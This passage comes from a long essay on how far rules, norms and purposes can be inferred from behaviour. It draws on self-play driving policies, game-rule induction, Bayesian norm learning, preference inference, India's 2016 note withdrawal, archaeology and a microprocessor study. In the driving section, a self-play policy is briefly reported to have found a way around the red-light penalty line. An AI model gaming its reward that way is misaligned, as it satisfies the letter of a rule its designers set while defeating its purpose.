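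Spiced self-play also can't show whether human driving teaches the rule about stop signs, because the policy doesn't observe stop signs or traffic lights. It observes only its own state, nearby road users, lanes, painted lines and road edges. If it waits at a junction, it must be responding to the road layout or the other vehicles.

### Learning from camera views

In all these studies, the software gave the policy the exact positions of everything, which could include cars hidden behind other cars. Two projects from 2026 replaced this information with images from each car's point of view.

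In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model by self-play, then trained a student model to imitate it from images. The teacher received exact positions because reinforcement learning from images would have taken too much computation with the large network they wanted. The student then drove every car in a simulator that draws vehicles and people as plain boxes. In each situation the student reached, the software computed the path the teacher would have taken, and the student learned to match it. Finally, the team adapted the student's visual system to real photographs by training it on pairs of real and simplified views, leaving the path-planning part unchanged.

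The student learned to drive without human trajectories to imitate. It scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a test with realistic images. The same kind of network scored 35.7 when trained on human driving alone and 38.1 when simulated data was added. Compared with the network trained only on human driving, the student did much better on medium scenes (51.9 against 34.6) but worse on the most extreme ones (21.6 against 32.5). People contributed to the visual stage, because making a simplified version of a real photograph requires knowing where its vehicles and lanes are.

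*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy, Alberti, that learned to see and drive at the same time without a teacher, using reinforcement learning on rendered images. After about 35 million kilometres of training, it performed nearly as well as a version that received exact positions, and it did better than that version on street layouts from Waymo's recordings. It also learned to slow down where walls or parked cars blocked its view and speed up again once the road was clear. Alberti learned this because its view was limited, whereas a policy that always receives information about what is behind a wall has no reason to learn it.

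Yin and colleagues also removed two inputs that their simulator had previously supplied: the car's distance from the middle of the lane and its angle to the lane. Alberti had to infer these from the image, which brings it closer to learning from raw observation. But the image is still a kind of diagram, in which pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles each have their own colour and each driver sees only the traffic lights that apply to it. On a real street, a learner would have to discover that these are different kinds of thing and work out which light governs which lane. The destinations also lay along the lane network, and running a red light stopped the car for the rest of the episode. Alberti therefore learned to perceive the road from a simplified image, but its training still included most of what GIGAFLOW's designers had supplied about the rules.

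### Which parts of the junction the policies recovered

The results divide roughly along the lines of the four kinds of structure at a junction:

| Part of the junction | What the policies learned | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Physical layout | How to use lanes, edges and lines, and in Alberti's case how to see them | A map, or images drawn from one |
| Function: crossing without a crash | Recovered well, at least among copies | Self-play with a penalty for collisions |
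| Convention: which side to drive on | Followed correctly in most cases | Lane directions and rewards in GIGAFLOW and Tartu; probably starting positions and destinations in spiced self-play |
| Convention: who goes first | Settled among copies in Tartu, often against the local rule; more yielding with human data | Self-play, then 30 minutes of human driving |
| Rule: stop at a red light | Followed with exceptions, including a way around the line | A penalty that people wrote |
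| Rule: stop at a stop sign, even when the road is empty | Not learned in Tartu; unclear in GIGAFLOW | No reward for it in Tartu |

Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that the Tartu simulator has no penalty for running stop signs. The policy's response to red lights suggests that such a penalty would have made it stop at least some of the time, though it might also have found a way around the penalty, as it did at red lights.

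Supporters of the compromise could also give a spiced policy the positions of stop signs and test whether it stops when the road is empty, which has not been tried. Thirty minutes of driving might not be enough, because 200 nine-second clips probably contain very few stops at empty junctions. The experiment would be easy to repeat with 30 hours, and it would show whether a policy can learn a rule from human driving when its rewards don't encourage following it.

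## Whether rules and purposes can be inferred from behaviour

The self-play drivers that ignored stop signs had never seen anyone obey one. A learner that watches real traffic has more evidence, even if nobody explains anything to it. It can see cars stop when the road is empty, look for a rule that would account for this, and perhaps work out the rule's purpose. Experiments suggest that a learner can often find the rule. Working out its purpose is harder, because behaviour alone provably doesn't reveal what people want.

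### Recovering a game's rules from records of play

Games are a good test of rule inference because their rules are already written down. In the General Game Playing competition, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it. *Inductive general game playing* (Cropper, Evans and Law, 2019) reverses the task, so that the program receives records of play and has to find the rules. It uses 50 games, including checkers, Sudoku and rock paper scissors. For each game, the program has to learn which moves are legal, how the position changes after a move, when the game ends, and what reward each player gets.

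The records came from 1,000 rounds of each game, played by simulated players who chose legal moves at random. Each record is a list of facts. In rock paper scissors, these might be that the score is 0–0, that one player chose rock and the other paper, and that the score is then 0–1. The learner also starts with the fact that paper beats rock. From many such records, it should find that a player's score rises by one when their choice beats the other player's, and otherwise stays the same.

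Cropper and colleagues tested four programs that search for a set of logical rules implying all the true facts in the examples and none of the false ones. Each task was to learn one of the four kinds of rule for one game, and the best program solved 40% of the tasks perfectly. It found the complete rule for when the game ends in 52% of games and for which moves are legal in 44%, but for how the position changes in only 18%. The programs mostly ran out of time instead of settling on a wrong rule, so searching was probably a bigger obstacle than a lack of evidence. In Connect Four, for example, the standard reward rule contains 72 elementary conditions, and it would need more than 400 without the idea of a line of pieces, which the learner had to invent.

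A much simpler method predicted by looking up the five most similar positions in its memory. It averaged 80% accuracy on a measure that gives true and false facts equal weight, close to the best program's 86%, but it did not get the rules for changes in position completely right in any game. A learner can therefore predict a game fairly well without having its rules, although small errors add up when it plans many moves ahead.

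All of these learners received data that listed every legal move at each point, so they could treat any unlisted move as illegal. An observer of real play sees only the moves that people choose. Comparable help for Searle's football observers would be the score, the number of attempts left and a list of permitted plays at every moment.

Random play made the records more informative too. If a player chooses at random among 20 legal moves, the chance that a particular one never appears in 100 visits to the same position is only 0.6%, so a move's absence is good evidence that it is illegal. Human players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so someone who saw only the first moves of chess games recorded before 1800 might think that almost every first move except moving the king's pawn was illegal.

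Cropper and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Kaiser, that came closer to learning from raw observation. It learned the legal moves and winning conditions of several board games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, from videos. But the videos included examples of incorrect play, so the system could compare correct and incorrect play, which ordinary games don't allow.

### Newer systems that infer rules

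Later work has made the search faster and reduced the help it needs. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes a way to discard useless candidate rules before the search begins. In one game about buttons and lights, this made learning a rule for changes in position at least 15 times faster, though learning a rule from another game still hit the time limit. *Finite Automata Extraction* (2025) learns from gameplay video and expresses the result as a program in a language its designers built for the purpose. The system in *One Life to Learn* (2025) infers the laws of a dangerous, partly random world from a single episode, without goals or rewards, but it receives the complete state of that world as a list of objects and their properties.

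Other recent systems rely on a language model. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose rules and a conventional logic program check them. If a rule failed, the model received some of the examples the rule got wrong and tried again. With each of three language models, the system solved all 30 test tasks, nine of which came from Cropper and colleagues' games. Popper, a program that uses no language model, also solved all 30, so these tasks were easier than the full set and the score isn't comparable with the earlier 40%.

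Benterki and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with an arbitrary label, so that the models couldn't use a word such as "parent" as a clue. The models still solved every task, but needed between 1.36 and 1.67 times as many attempts. They didn't need the names, although they had learned about logic and programming from human text.

A more active approach lets the learner choose what to try. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026), a language model writes a program that predicts what each action in an unfamiliar game will do. Separate software runs the program against everything that has happened so far and reports any wrong predictions. The model corrects the program, uses it to plan, and stops to reconsider as soon as an action has an unexpected result. With this method, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, compared with 58.7% in its developer's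 own coding software. GPT-6 Astra solved all 21 public DiG-bench games with the same method.

Writing the rules as a program seems to help. On ten of the hardest ARC-AGI-3 games, another model scored 72.9% with a program and 58.8% with its theory in prose. Zeng and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a system can discover unfamiliar rules by acting, at least in small worlds where every action gets a prompt and consistent response.

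A language model's prior knowledge is a particular problem in tests with familiar games, since the model has read the rules of chess, for example, many times. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses chess, poker, dice and blackjack, but adds hidden rules to each. Only the added rules fairly test what a model can infer from the play.

In one of Benterki and colleagues' tasks, which had no negative examples, Popper learned a rule that fitted the data by coincidence. People watching others obey a rule often face a similar difficulty, because they rarely see anyone break it.

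### Learning a group's norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) studied how a newcomer could learn a group's norms, or shared expectations about what members must and must not do. Their simulated agents live beside a river and eat apples. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and some of the land belongs to particular agents. One norm forbids taking apples from another agent's land. Another requires agents in the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted.

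The newcomer assumes that everyone else follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests, and learns in four steps:

1. **List the candidates.** The software combines a set of basic conditions, such as how dirty the river is, into 68 possible norms. The newcomer starts with a low probability for each.
2. **Work out what each norm would lead people to do.** For each candidate ν, the newcomer calculates the value Q of every action a that another agent could take in situation s, including the cost of breaking the norm. It then assumes that the agent chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q^ν(s, a)), so better actions are more likely but mistakes can happen.
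3. **Update.** After seeing an action, it multiplies the probability of each norm by the probability of that action under the norm, and rescales the result. This is Bayes' rule, which the newcomer applies to each norm separately.
4. **Comply.** It obeys every norm whose probability is above a threshold, such as 95%. In some experiments, it instead picked norms at random according to their probabilities and followed those for a few steps.

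Suppose an agent passes an apple on a neighbour's land. Taking the apple is worth 1 to the agent and walking past is worth 0, but if there is a norm against taking it, breaking the norm subtracts 3. The formula gives a 27% chance of walking past without the norm and 88% with it. Seeing the agent walk past therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3. If the newcomer initially gives the norm a 5% probability, one such observation raises it to 15%, and five raise it to just above 95%.

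The newcomer learns much less from the same action if the agent didn't want the apple. If the agent is full and taking the apple is worth −2, it walks past 88% of the time without the norm and 99% with it. Each observation raises the odds that the norm exists by a factor of only 1.13, so the newcomer needs about 49 observations to go from 5% to 95% confidence. Similarly, a car stopping at an empty junction is much stronger evidence of a rule about stop signs than a car stopping to avoid crossing traffic, whose driver would have stopped anyway.

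Oldenburg and Tan point out that punishment would be evidence of a norm, although their agents never punished one another. To add punishment to the example, suppose that others punish half of all thefts if there is a norm and react angrily to 1% of them if there isn't.

| What the newcomer sees | Effect on the odds | Probability of the norm, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| An agent walks past an apple it doesn't want | × 1.13 | 5.6% |
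| An agent walks past an apple it wants | × 3.3 | 15% |
| An agent takes the apple and others punish it | × 8.2 | 30% |
| An agent takes the apple and nobody reacts | × 0.08 | 0.4% |

Seeing someone break a suspected rule helps an observer tell whether the rule exists, because others are much more likely to punish the violation if it does and to ignore it if it doesn't. Obedience is usually weaker evidence, because the observer would expect the same behaviour either way. For example, fifty cars stopping at a busy junction are about as likely if drivers are only avoiding crashes as if they are following a rule. But a police officer is much more likely to fine a driver for rolling through an empty junction if there is a rule. In the real world, obedience may still provide most of the evidence in total, because it is far more common than punishment.

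### What the newcomer got wrong

When the other agents followed five norms, the newcomer had found 83% of them on average after 300 steps. Earlier methods that learned from trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms the newcomer inferred were real, and only 6% were when the group had just one norm.

Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, such as a duty that started at a different level of pollution. Others arose by accident from the environment. The newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because it had never seen anyone do so. The cleaners had kept the river from getting that dirty. Punishment would not have corrected this mistake, since nobody had the chance to break the imaginary rule and go unpunished.

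The newcomer also made the opposite mistake, taking a rule that was hard to follow for one that didn't exist. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After a full run, the newcomer gave this rule a probability of only 40%.

Duties were generally harder to pass on than prohibitions. In another experiment, new agents regularly replaced old ones. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot its duties when agents lived for 600 steps. Each duty applied to a single role, so a new agent had only one or two others to learn it from, and situations that called for it were less frequent.

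The designers also made the inference easier by choosing the basic conditions on the candidate list, including territory and the different roles. The newcomer could only combine these conditions, and never had to discover that a patch of ground could belong to someone.

The calculation also requires the newcomer to know roughly what the other agents want. It learned from an agent walking past an apple because it knew that apples are valuable. An observer who wrongly thought everyone was hungry would mistake a lack of appetite for respect for property. A learner therefore needs some idea of people's wants to infer their rules, and it cannot observe those wants directly either.

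### Telling wants from mistakes

Suppose a man walks to a bakery at six every morning, finds it closed and goes home. Most people would say he wants bread and is wrong about the opening hours. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can establish this without assumptions about how people turn their wants into actions.

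In one thought experiment, an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. This behaviour is the person's policy, π. An explanation of the policy has two parts. The reward function R gives how much the person values each action, and the planner p turns those values into actions and includes all the person's errors. The explanation fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. The man's behaviour therefore fits an endless range of explanations, including three extreme ones:

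- He wants to do exactly what he does, and never makes a mistake.
- He wants to avoid everything he does, and always chooses the worst option by his own standards.
- He wants nothing at all, and behaves this way regardless.

The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of p and R, written K(p, R). Any explanation that fits can be used to compute the policy, by applying p to R. A few more lines of code then turn the policy into one of the extreme explanations. For the man who wants nothing, this gives

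K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where p_π is the planner that always produces π, 0 is a reward function that values everything equally, and c is the length of the extra code. The extreme explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than any other, including the shortest one. Simplicity also can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite. Reversing both the wants and the way the planner responds to them leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

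This argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation had the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that sensible explanations are considerably longer than the extreme ones, because they have to specify exactly how large each human bias is and when it occurs. They offer reasons for this but call it a conjecture. Even without this conjecture, simplicity is no reason to choose the sensible explanation over the extreme ones.

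### Why people usually manage anyway

People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and suggest building a small set of these into AI systems. Many existing systems already assume that people usually choose what is best for them, with some random errors, as does Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer. This assumption rules out the man who always chooses the worst option, but it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, as the man at the bakery does.

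Human-generated data wouldn't solve the problem by itself either. If the man says "I thought it opened at six", that remark is also part of his behaviour, and the extreme explanations can account for it too. The remark helps only an observer who assumes that people usually mean what they say. The theorem is therefore an objection to learning what people want without assumptions, whether from human-generated data or from physical observation.

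In practice, watching someone in different situations helps reveal what they want if the observer assumes that people's errors are limited and follow recognisable patterns. If the bakery puts up a sign with its hours and the man starts coming at eight, it looks far more likely that he was mistaken about the hours than that he wanted to find the doors locked. For a perfectly rational person, observing enough different situations would in principle reveal their wants, apart from the scale on which those wants are measured. For someone who makes mistakes, variety alone cannot remove the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already covers every situation, including the one with the sign.

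The most important reply for modelling is that prediction may not require distinguishing wants from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can predict the person perfectly, so all the explanations that fit give the same predictions. To predict the man in new situations, a learner would probably need an internal variable for bread and another for when he expects the bakery to open, because these make his behaviour easier to summarise, but it would not need to label one as a want and the other as a mistake.

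The distinction matters when a system has to help people instead of predicting them. A robot helping the man should tell him the opening hours if he wanted to go inside, but leave him alone if he really wanted to visit a locked door. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that acts on a wrong guess about a person's reward function may do very badly by that person's own standards.

An observer can record that a vending machine takes a coin and gives nothing back, but calling the machine broken requires knowing what it is supposed to do. The observer could watch which machines people kick, report or repair, and guess that repairs bring a machine closer to its purpose. This is a good guess, but it assumes that people repair things to get what they want.

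### India's banknotes in November 2016

A change in the law on money tests what observation can reveal about an institution, because the law can change without any physical change at the same time. On 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight, though the notes themselves stayed the same. The Reserve Bank of India's *Withdrawal of Legal Tender Status for ₹ 500 and ₹ 1000 Notes* (2016) immediately stated what had changed and what people could do with the notes. They could deposit them in a bank account from 10 November, or exchange up to 4,000 rupees' worth for other cash. Cash machines would stay shut on 9 November, and the ordinary deadline for deposits and exchanges was 30 December.

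An observer with cameras in every Indian street, shop and bank, but no understanding of language, would see people reading and talking on the evening of 8 November, with no way to tell what about. The next day, it would find every cash machine out of use, which by itself might look like a technical fault. From 10 November, it could watch people bring two kinds of note to the banks. A Reserve Bank release from later that month, which the tax information site TaxHeal reproduced, covers the banks' activity up to 27 November, including the exchange of notes.

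The observer could recognise the change quickly if it had learned that institutions sometimes change overnight. Suppose it assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance to a type of note being cancelled on a particular day. A shop refuses a valid note 1% of the time, perhaps because it is torn, and refuses a cancelled note 90% of the time. Each refusal then multiplies the odds of a change by 90, so three independent refusals raise the probability of a change to about 88%. An observer that treated the old rule as permanent would weigh the refusals against years of successful payments, and would take far longer to revise the rule.

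Some details would take longer however good its reasoning was:

| Fact | When the announcement gave it | When behaviour could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The notes no longer worked as ordinary money | 8 November | From 9 November, as people refused or exchanged them |
| The 4,000 rupee limit on exchanges | 8 November | From 10 November, at bank counters |
| The 30 December deadline | 8 November | After it had passed, more than seven weeks later |
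| The government's stated reasons | 8 November | Not from the use of the notes |

Knowledge can come too late to be useful, since someone who learns about a deadline by watching it pass has already missed it. The delay arose because the new rule began as words and affected how the notes were used only through people who understood those words. The observer could learn the rule without language because the shopkeepers and bank clerks had already used language to learn it.

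Some legal details might never have shown up in behaviour. The Reserve Bank of India's *Withdrawal of the legal tender character of the existing and any older series banknotes* (2016), a circular issued the next day, stated that the old notes would remain legal tender for certain transactions until 11 November. If nobody attempted one of these transactions in those three days, a camera would have no payment to record. Even a recorded payment would be ambiguous, since the note would change hands in the same way whether the recipient accepted it because the law required it or because they planned to take it to the bank.

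Forged notes create a different problem. The Indian government said in a notification, reproduced in TaxHeal's *Rs 500 / Rs 1000 Bank Note withdrawal Notification of Govt of India* (2016), that people had difficulty telling genuine notes from fakes. A forgery that nobody detects buys the same goods as a genuine note, so watching how people use it doesn't reveal that it is forged. An observer that had followed the note from the printing press would know this without needing an explanation in words.

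The reasons for the withdrawal are the hardest part to infer. The Reserve Bank listed counterfeiting, undeclared wealth held in cash, and the funding of terrorism with fake notes. An observer might see people bringing large hoards of cash to banks, but many different aims could have led to the same policy and the same queues. An observer that could read the notice would immediately learn the government's stated reasons. But whether those were the real reasons depends on what the government wanted, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, and even a reader would have to make assumptions about how governments act and when they tell the truth.

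## What people have reconstructed without writing or language

Real people have faced problems similar to that of the imaginary observer who watched India's banknotes without understanding language. Archaeologists study societies that left objects but no writing they can read. Engineers take apart machines that came without plans. Some deaf people grow up among hearing relatives with whom they share no language. How far these people get is useful evidence because nobody doubts that they are capable learners.

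### Objects that came without explanations

In *Archeological Theory and Method* (1954), the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked the conclusions that archaeologists draw from ancient remains by difficulty. He thought the techniques people used to make things were the easiest to work out, followed by how they made their living, then their social and political institutions, and finally their religious life. A flint axe, for example, has marks from the blows that shaped it, and bones in a rubbish pit show what people ate. A rich grave among poor ones suggests that some people ranked above others, but it doesn't show whether they inherited or earned that rank, and the mourners' beliefs may have left no trace.

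Hawkes spent only about half a page on the ranking, which other archaeologists later turned into a "ladder of inference" and attacked. Evans (1998), in *Historicism, chronology and straw men*, considers Hawkes much underrated. One critic, Lewis Binford, argued in the 1960s that the limits came from archaeologists' methods rather than the remains, since institutions affect how people make, share and throw away all kinds of things. Course notes from Brown University (2011) summarise John Moreland's objection that objects studied in the right context can be as useful as texts, and can provide evidence about peasants as well as elites.

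These objections are persuasive for institutions that affected many objects, because an observer can find the same information in many places, as with the cars in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. They are less persuasive for an unusual object whose surroundings reveal little about it.

Roman dodecahedra are the best-known example of an artifact whose purpose nobody knows. They are hollow bronze objects with 12 five-sided faces, a round hole in each face and a knob at each of the 20 corners. Live Science's *Roman dodecahedron* puts the number found at 120 or more, all from the empire's north-western provinces and dating from the late second to the late fourth century. Archaeologists have measured and weighed them and worked out how metalworkers cast them, but no surviving text from the period mentions them and no surviving picture shows one.

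Evidence from the objects rules out some ideas about their purpose. They range from about 4 to 11 centimetres across, and their holes vary too, so they can't all have been the same measuring gauge. More than half of those with a known location came from towns and other settlements, and under a fifth from military camps, so they probably weren't mainly military equipment. A similar Roman object with 20 faces has holes in only two of them, which would make it useless for knitting and counts against the theory that the objects were frames for knitting gloves. According to Live Science, the archaeologist Michael Guggenberger thinks most of the 50 or more published theories are wrong or highly improbable.

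Experiments with copies can't settle the question either. *A Functional Reassessment of Roman Dodecahedra* tests whether people could have used the dodecahedra to form wax pieces of a standard size. A success would show that the dodecahedra could do this, but not that anyone used them that way, just as opening a paint tin with a screwdriver doesn't show why people make screwdrivers.

Watching someone use a dodecahedron for an afternoon would probably rule out most of the remaining theories about its purpose. That is what the third level of access, seeing people act, adds to the second, which includes only their artifacts. If the dodecahedron was a ritual object, as many archaeologists suspect, watching would show how people handled it but might not show what they thought it did.

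### Gears that follow the sky

Investigators have done much better with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with bronze gears that divers recovered from a shipwreck. Only about a third of it survives, in 82 corroded fragments that contain 30 gears. In 2005, researchers examined the fragments with X-ray computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at many angles. They used the images to work out how the back of the machine predicted eclipses and reproduced the Moon's uneven speed across the sky.

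The Antikythera mechanism's purpose was easier to identify than a Roman dodecahedron's because its gears model astronomical cycles that people can still observe. One gear has 223 teeth, and eclipses repeat in a similar pattern after 223 lunar months. Someone who knew no Greek but had recorded eclipses for long enough could have connected the two. The mechanism also tracks the four-year cycle of the Olympic Games, but observing the sky would not have explained that cycle.

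Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021), in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, tackled the front of the machine, where most of the gears are missing. They concluded that it showed the Sun, Moon and five planets moving on a set of rings. They drew on several kinds of evidence:

| Part of the reconstruction | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Two plates mounted in front of the main wheel | Pillars on the wheel, with holes for pins |
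| Planets shown as small spheres on rings, in a certain order | A description on the back cover |
| Cycles of Venus and Saturn | The numbers 462 and 442 on the front cover |
| Cycles of Mercury, Mars and Jupiter | Calculation from periods recorded by Babylonian astronomers |
| Gears for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn | No surviving gears, only the limited space and the cycles they had to reproduce |
| A pointer for the places where the Moon crosses the Sun's path | None; the team added it as a plausible feature |

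The team reconstructed the gears for Venus by combining the writing with evidence from the metal. As seen from Earth, Venus repeats a cycle of movements relative to the Sun. Babylonian astronomers knew a rough rule, that Venus completes 5 cycles in 8 years, and a more accurate one of 720 cycles in 1,151 years. But 1,151 is a prime number, so reproducing the accurate rule would take a gear with 1,151 teeth. The number 462 on the front cover led researchers to a third rule, 289 cycles in 462 years. If a full cycle is counted as 360 degrees, this rule differs from the accurate one by less than a tenth of a degree over a century, while the rough rule differs by almost 20 degrees.

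The new rule also suits gears, because 289 is 17 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. One surviving gear has 63 teeth, which is 3 × 3 × 7, so it shares factors with 462. Freeth and colleagues fitted it into this arrangement:

51/44 × 34/63 = 289/462.

A 51-tooth gear meshes with a 44-tooth gear. A 34-tooth gear on the same axle as the 44-tooth gear drives the 63-tooth gear through another gear that doesn't affect the ratio. The 63-tooth gear alone would have fitted many other ratios.

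The team also suggested how the designer could have found the rule. Adding the rough rule to twice the accurate one gives 1,445 cycles in 2,310 years, which simplifies to 289 in 462. They used similar combinations for planets whose numbers are unreadable, preferring results that let planets share gears. They say they cannot claim their model is a replica of the original.

The 2021 reconstruction therefore relied heavily on the human record, mainly because so much of the machine was lost. Someone with an intact mechanism could turn it through 462 years, count 289 cycles of one marker, and then look for a planet that moved in the same way. The inscriptions made up for missing parts, but even with an intact mechanism they would have been necessary for details such as the names of the months.

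### Numbers in knots and words on clay

The Incas recorded information on khipus, sets of knotted cords hanging from a main cord. In *The Ancient Quipu* (1912), Leland Locke showed that many of these knots represent decimal numbers. The knots nearest the free end of a cord give the units, the group above gives the tens, and so on. A cord with three knots near the top, two further down and a long knot with five turns near the end records 325.

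Readers can check this system without a translation because on some khipus one cord gives the total of several others. A wrong reading would match a three-digit total by chance only about once in a thousand times, so a few correct totals are strong evidence. Locke also had a written description of the decimal arrangement from three centuries earlier, by the chronicler Garcilaso de la Vega, whose mother belonged to the Inca nobility. But the totals would support the system even without his account.

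The knots don't show what the numbers count. In *Toward the Decipherment of a Set of Mid-Colonial Khipus from the Santa Valley, Coastal Peru* (2018), Manuel Medrano and Gary Urton tried to find out by comparing six khipus with a Spanish census from the 1670s. The census listed 132 people who owed tribute, and the khipus had almost the same number of cord groups. This suggested that each cord group stood for one person, and that the way a cord was tied to the main cord might indicate that person's social group. Medrano and Urton needed the census to work this out, although someone who had watched the khipus' maker go from house to house might have reached the same conclusion.

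Scholars have also used arithmetic to work out the meaning of a word in an unknown language. Linear A, an undeciphered script from Bronze Age Crete, has readable numerals. One word, which scholars pronounce *ku-ro*, often comes before a number equal to the sum of the numbers above it. It must therefore mean something like "total", but few other words can be tested so easily.

Scholars got further with the related script Linear B by combining patterns in the signs with knowledge of Cretan place names and Greek. In the 1940s, Alice Kober found sets of words that began with the same signs but ended differently, which suggested a language with grammatical endings. Michael Ventris built on her work by arranging the signs in a grid. Signs in the same row probably shared a consonant and signs in the same column a vowel, though he didn't yet know which ones. In 1952, he guessed that certain words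 found only on Cretan tablets were place names such as Knossos. The sounds in those names let him read other words, many of which turned out to be Greek. Later, a tablet he had not used supported his reading. It showed three-legged pots beside a word that his sign values spelled out as *ti-ri-po-de*, or "tripods".

Kober and Ventris recovered a good deal of Linear B's structure from the signs alone, but the meanings came from place names and a language that people had recorded elsewhere. Linear A shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can pronounce much of it approximately, but the words don't clearly match any known language. The Linear A tablets also contain nonlinguistic clues, such as totals and drawings of goods, but far too few to supply a whole vocabulary.

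### A chip with every wire exposed

Archaeologists might do better with more data. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied an artifact for which data was almost unlimited, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers. They applied methods from neuroscience to see whether these would reveal how the chip works. Enthusiasts had already photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. The resulting simulator could run the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and let the researchers record or disable any transistor.

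Engineers describe the chip as a few parts with different jobs. Registers hold numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the other parts. The neuroscience methods found real patterns but did not lead to this description.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store information or control registers | How the groups work together to carry out instructions |
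| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference to whether the games started, and 1,560 stopped all three | The simple operations, such as addition, that the transistors perform |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | None of the five examples shown was directly related to the pixel's brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that looked like brain signals | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
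| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some real influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator, where the chip keeps results | The accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall* |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes information |

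Disabling transistors gave especially misleading results. Disabling some of them stopped one game but not the other two, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have claimed to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Donkey Kong simply needed an operation during startup that the other two games did not. The six patterns had a different problem, since Jonas and Kording recognised the clock only by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

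The test put the methods at a disadvantage in some respects. The simulator was too slow to run the games for long, so the recordings covered only the chip starting them up, and several of the methods could detect only simple relationships. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. They also think a researcher might find the addition circuit by looking for it specifically, if they understood binary numbers and could control the circuit's inputs.

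*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that wiring limits the possible explanations but doesn't determine the computation. This is right about explanation, but the wiring and knowledge of how a transistor behaves were enough to build a simulator that predicts what the chip will do next. Like Dennett's Martians, someone with only the simulator could predict every event without having the concept of a register or a game.

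Wang and Kording (2022) later improved on one of the methods in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They trained a neural network to tell from recordings whether one transistor affects another. To get correct answers for training, they used the simulator to alter each transistor that had distinct behaviour and recorded which others changed almost immediately. They trained the network on pairs from one half of the chip's transistors and tested it on pairs from the other half, recorded at different times. It did significantly better than Granger causality and other standard methods.

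This shows that experience with part of an artifact can teach a learner to interpret the rest. But the network learned which transistors influence one another, which is far from an engineer's description. It also needed the results of many experiments before it could judge new pairs of transistors from observation alone.

Experiments also have limits when the investigator can't see inside the machine. In *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (1956), Edward Moore proved that the results of any experiment on a machine could also have come from a different machine, unless the investigator knows some limit on the machine's complexity. Suppose a chip adds numbers correctly until it receives one particular sequence of 64 ones and zeros. An investigator trying a billion sequences a second could take up to 585 years to find it, but a look at the wiring might reveal the extra circuit. In *ChiProgramBench*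 (2026), language-model agents face a task of this kind, rebuilding efficient circuits from experiments on a chip's pins.

### Living among people who count

All these investigators had language, even when the people they studied had left no record of theirs. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Elizabet Spaepen, Marie Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional spoken or signed language. They communicated with hearing relatives and friends using their own gestures, known as homesign. They had jobs and handled money, so they had spent years among people who used exact numbers every day.

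The researchers asked the homesigners to retell short stories in which a number mattered, describe pictures of several objects, match the number of items in a set, and copy a number of knocks. They did well with numbers up to three. Above three, the number of fingers they held up or items they put out was often close, but not consistently exact. Unschooled hearing Nicaraguans did much better, so a lack of schooling doesn't explain the difference.

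Nicaraguan notes differ in appearance, so a person can use money without exact numbers. They can learn which notes buy more by recognising each one and seeing what it gets in a shop. The homesigners had therefore learned a useful part of the institution of money through the fourth level of access, interaction with people, without learning the system of exact numbers behind it.

People usually learn that system by reciting number words in a fixed order and matching each word to an object. Someone who can't hear the words sees only part of this procedure. The study is good evidence that people don't always learn exact numbers just by living among others who count. But it involved only four people, and because they lacked a conventional language as well as number words, it can't show which mattered more.

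### How far the human cases apply to AI

A machine would have some advantages over these people and lack others. The table compares what they had to work with.

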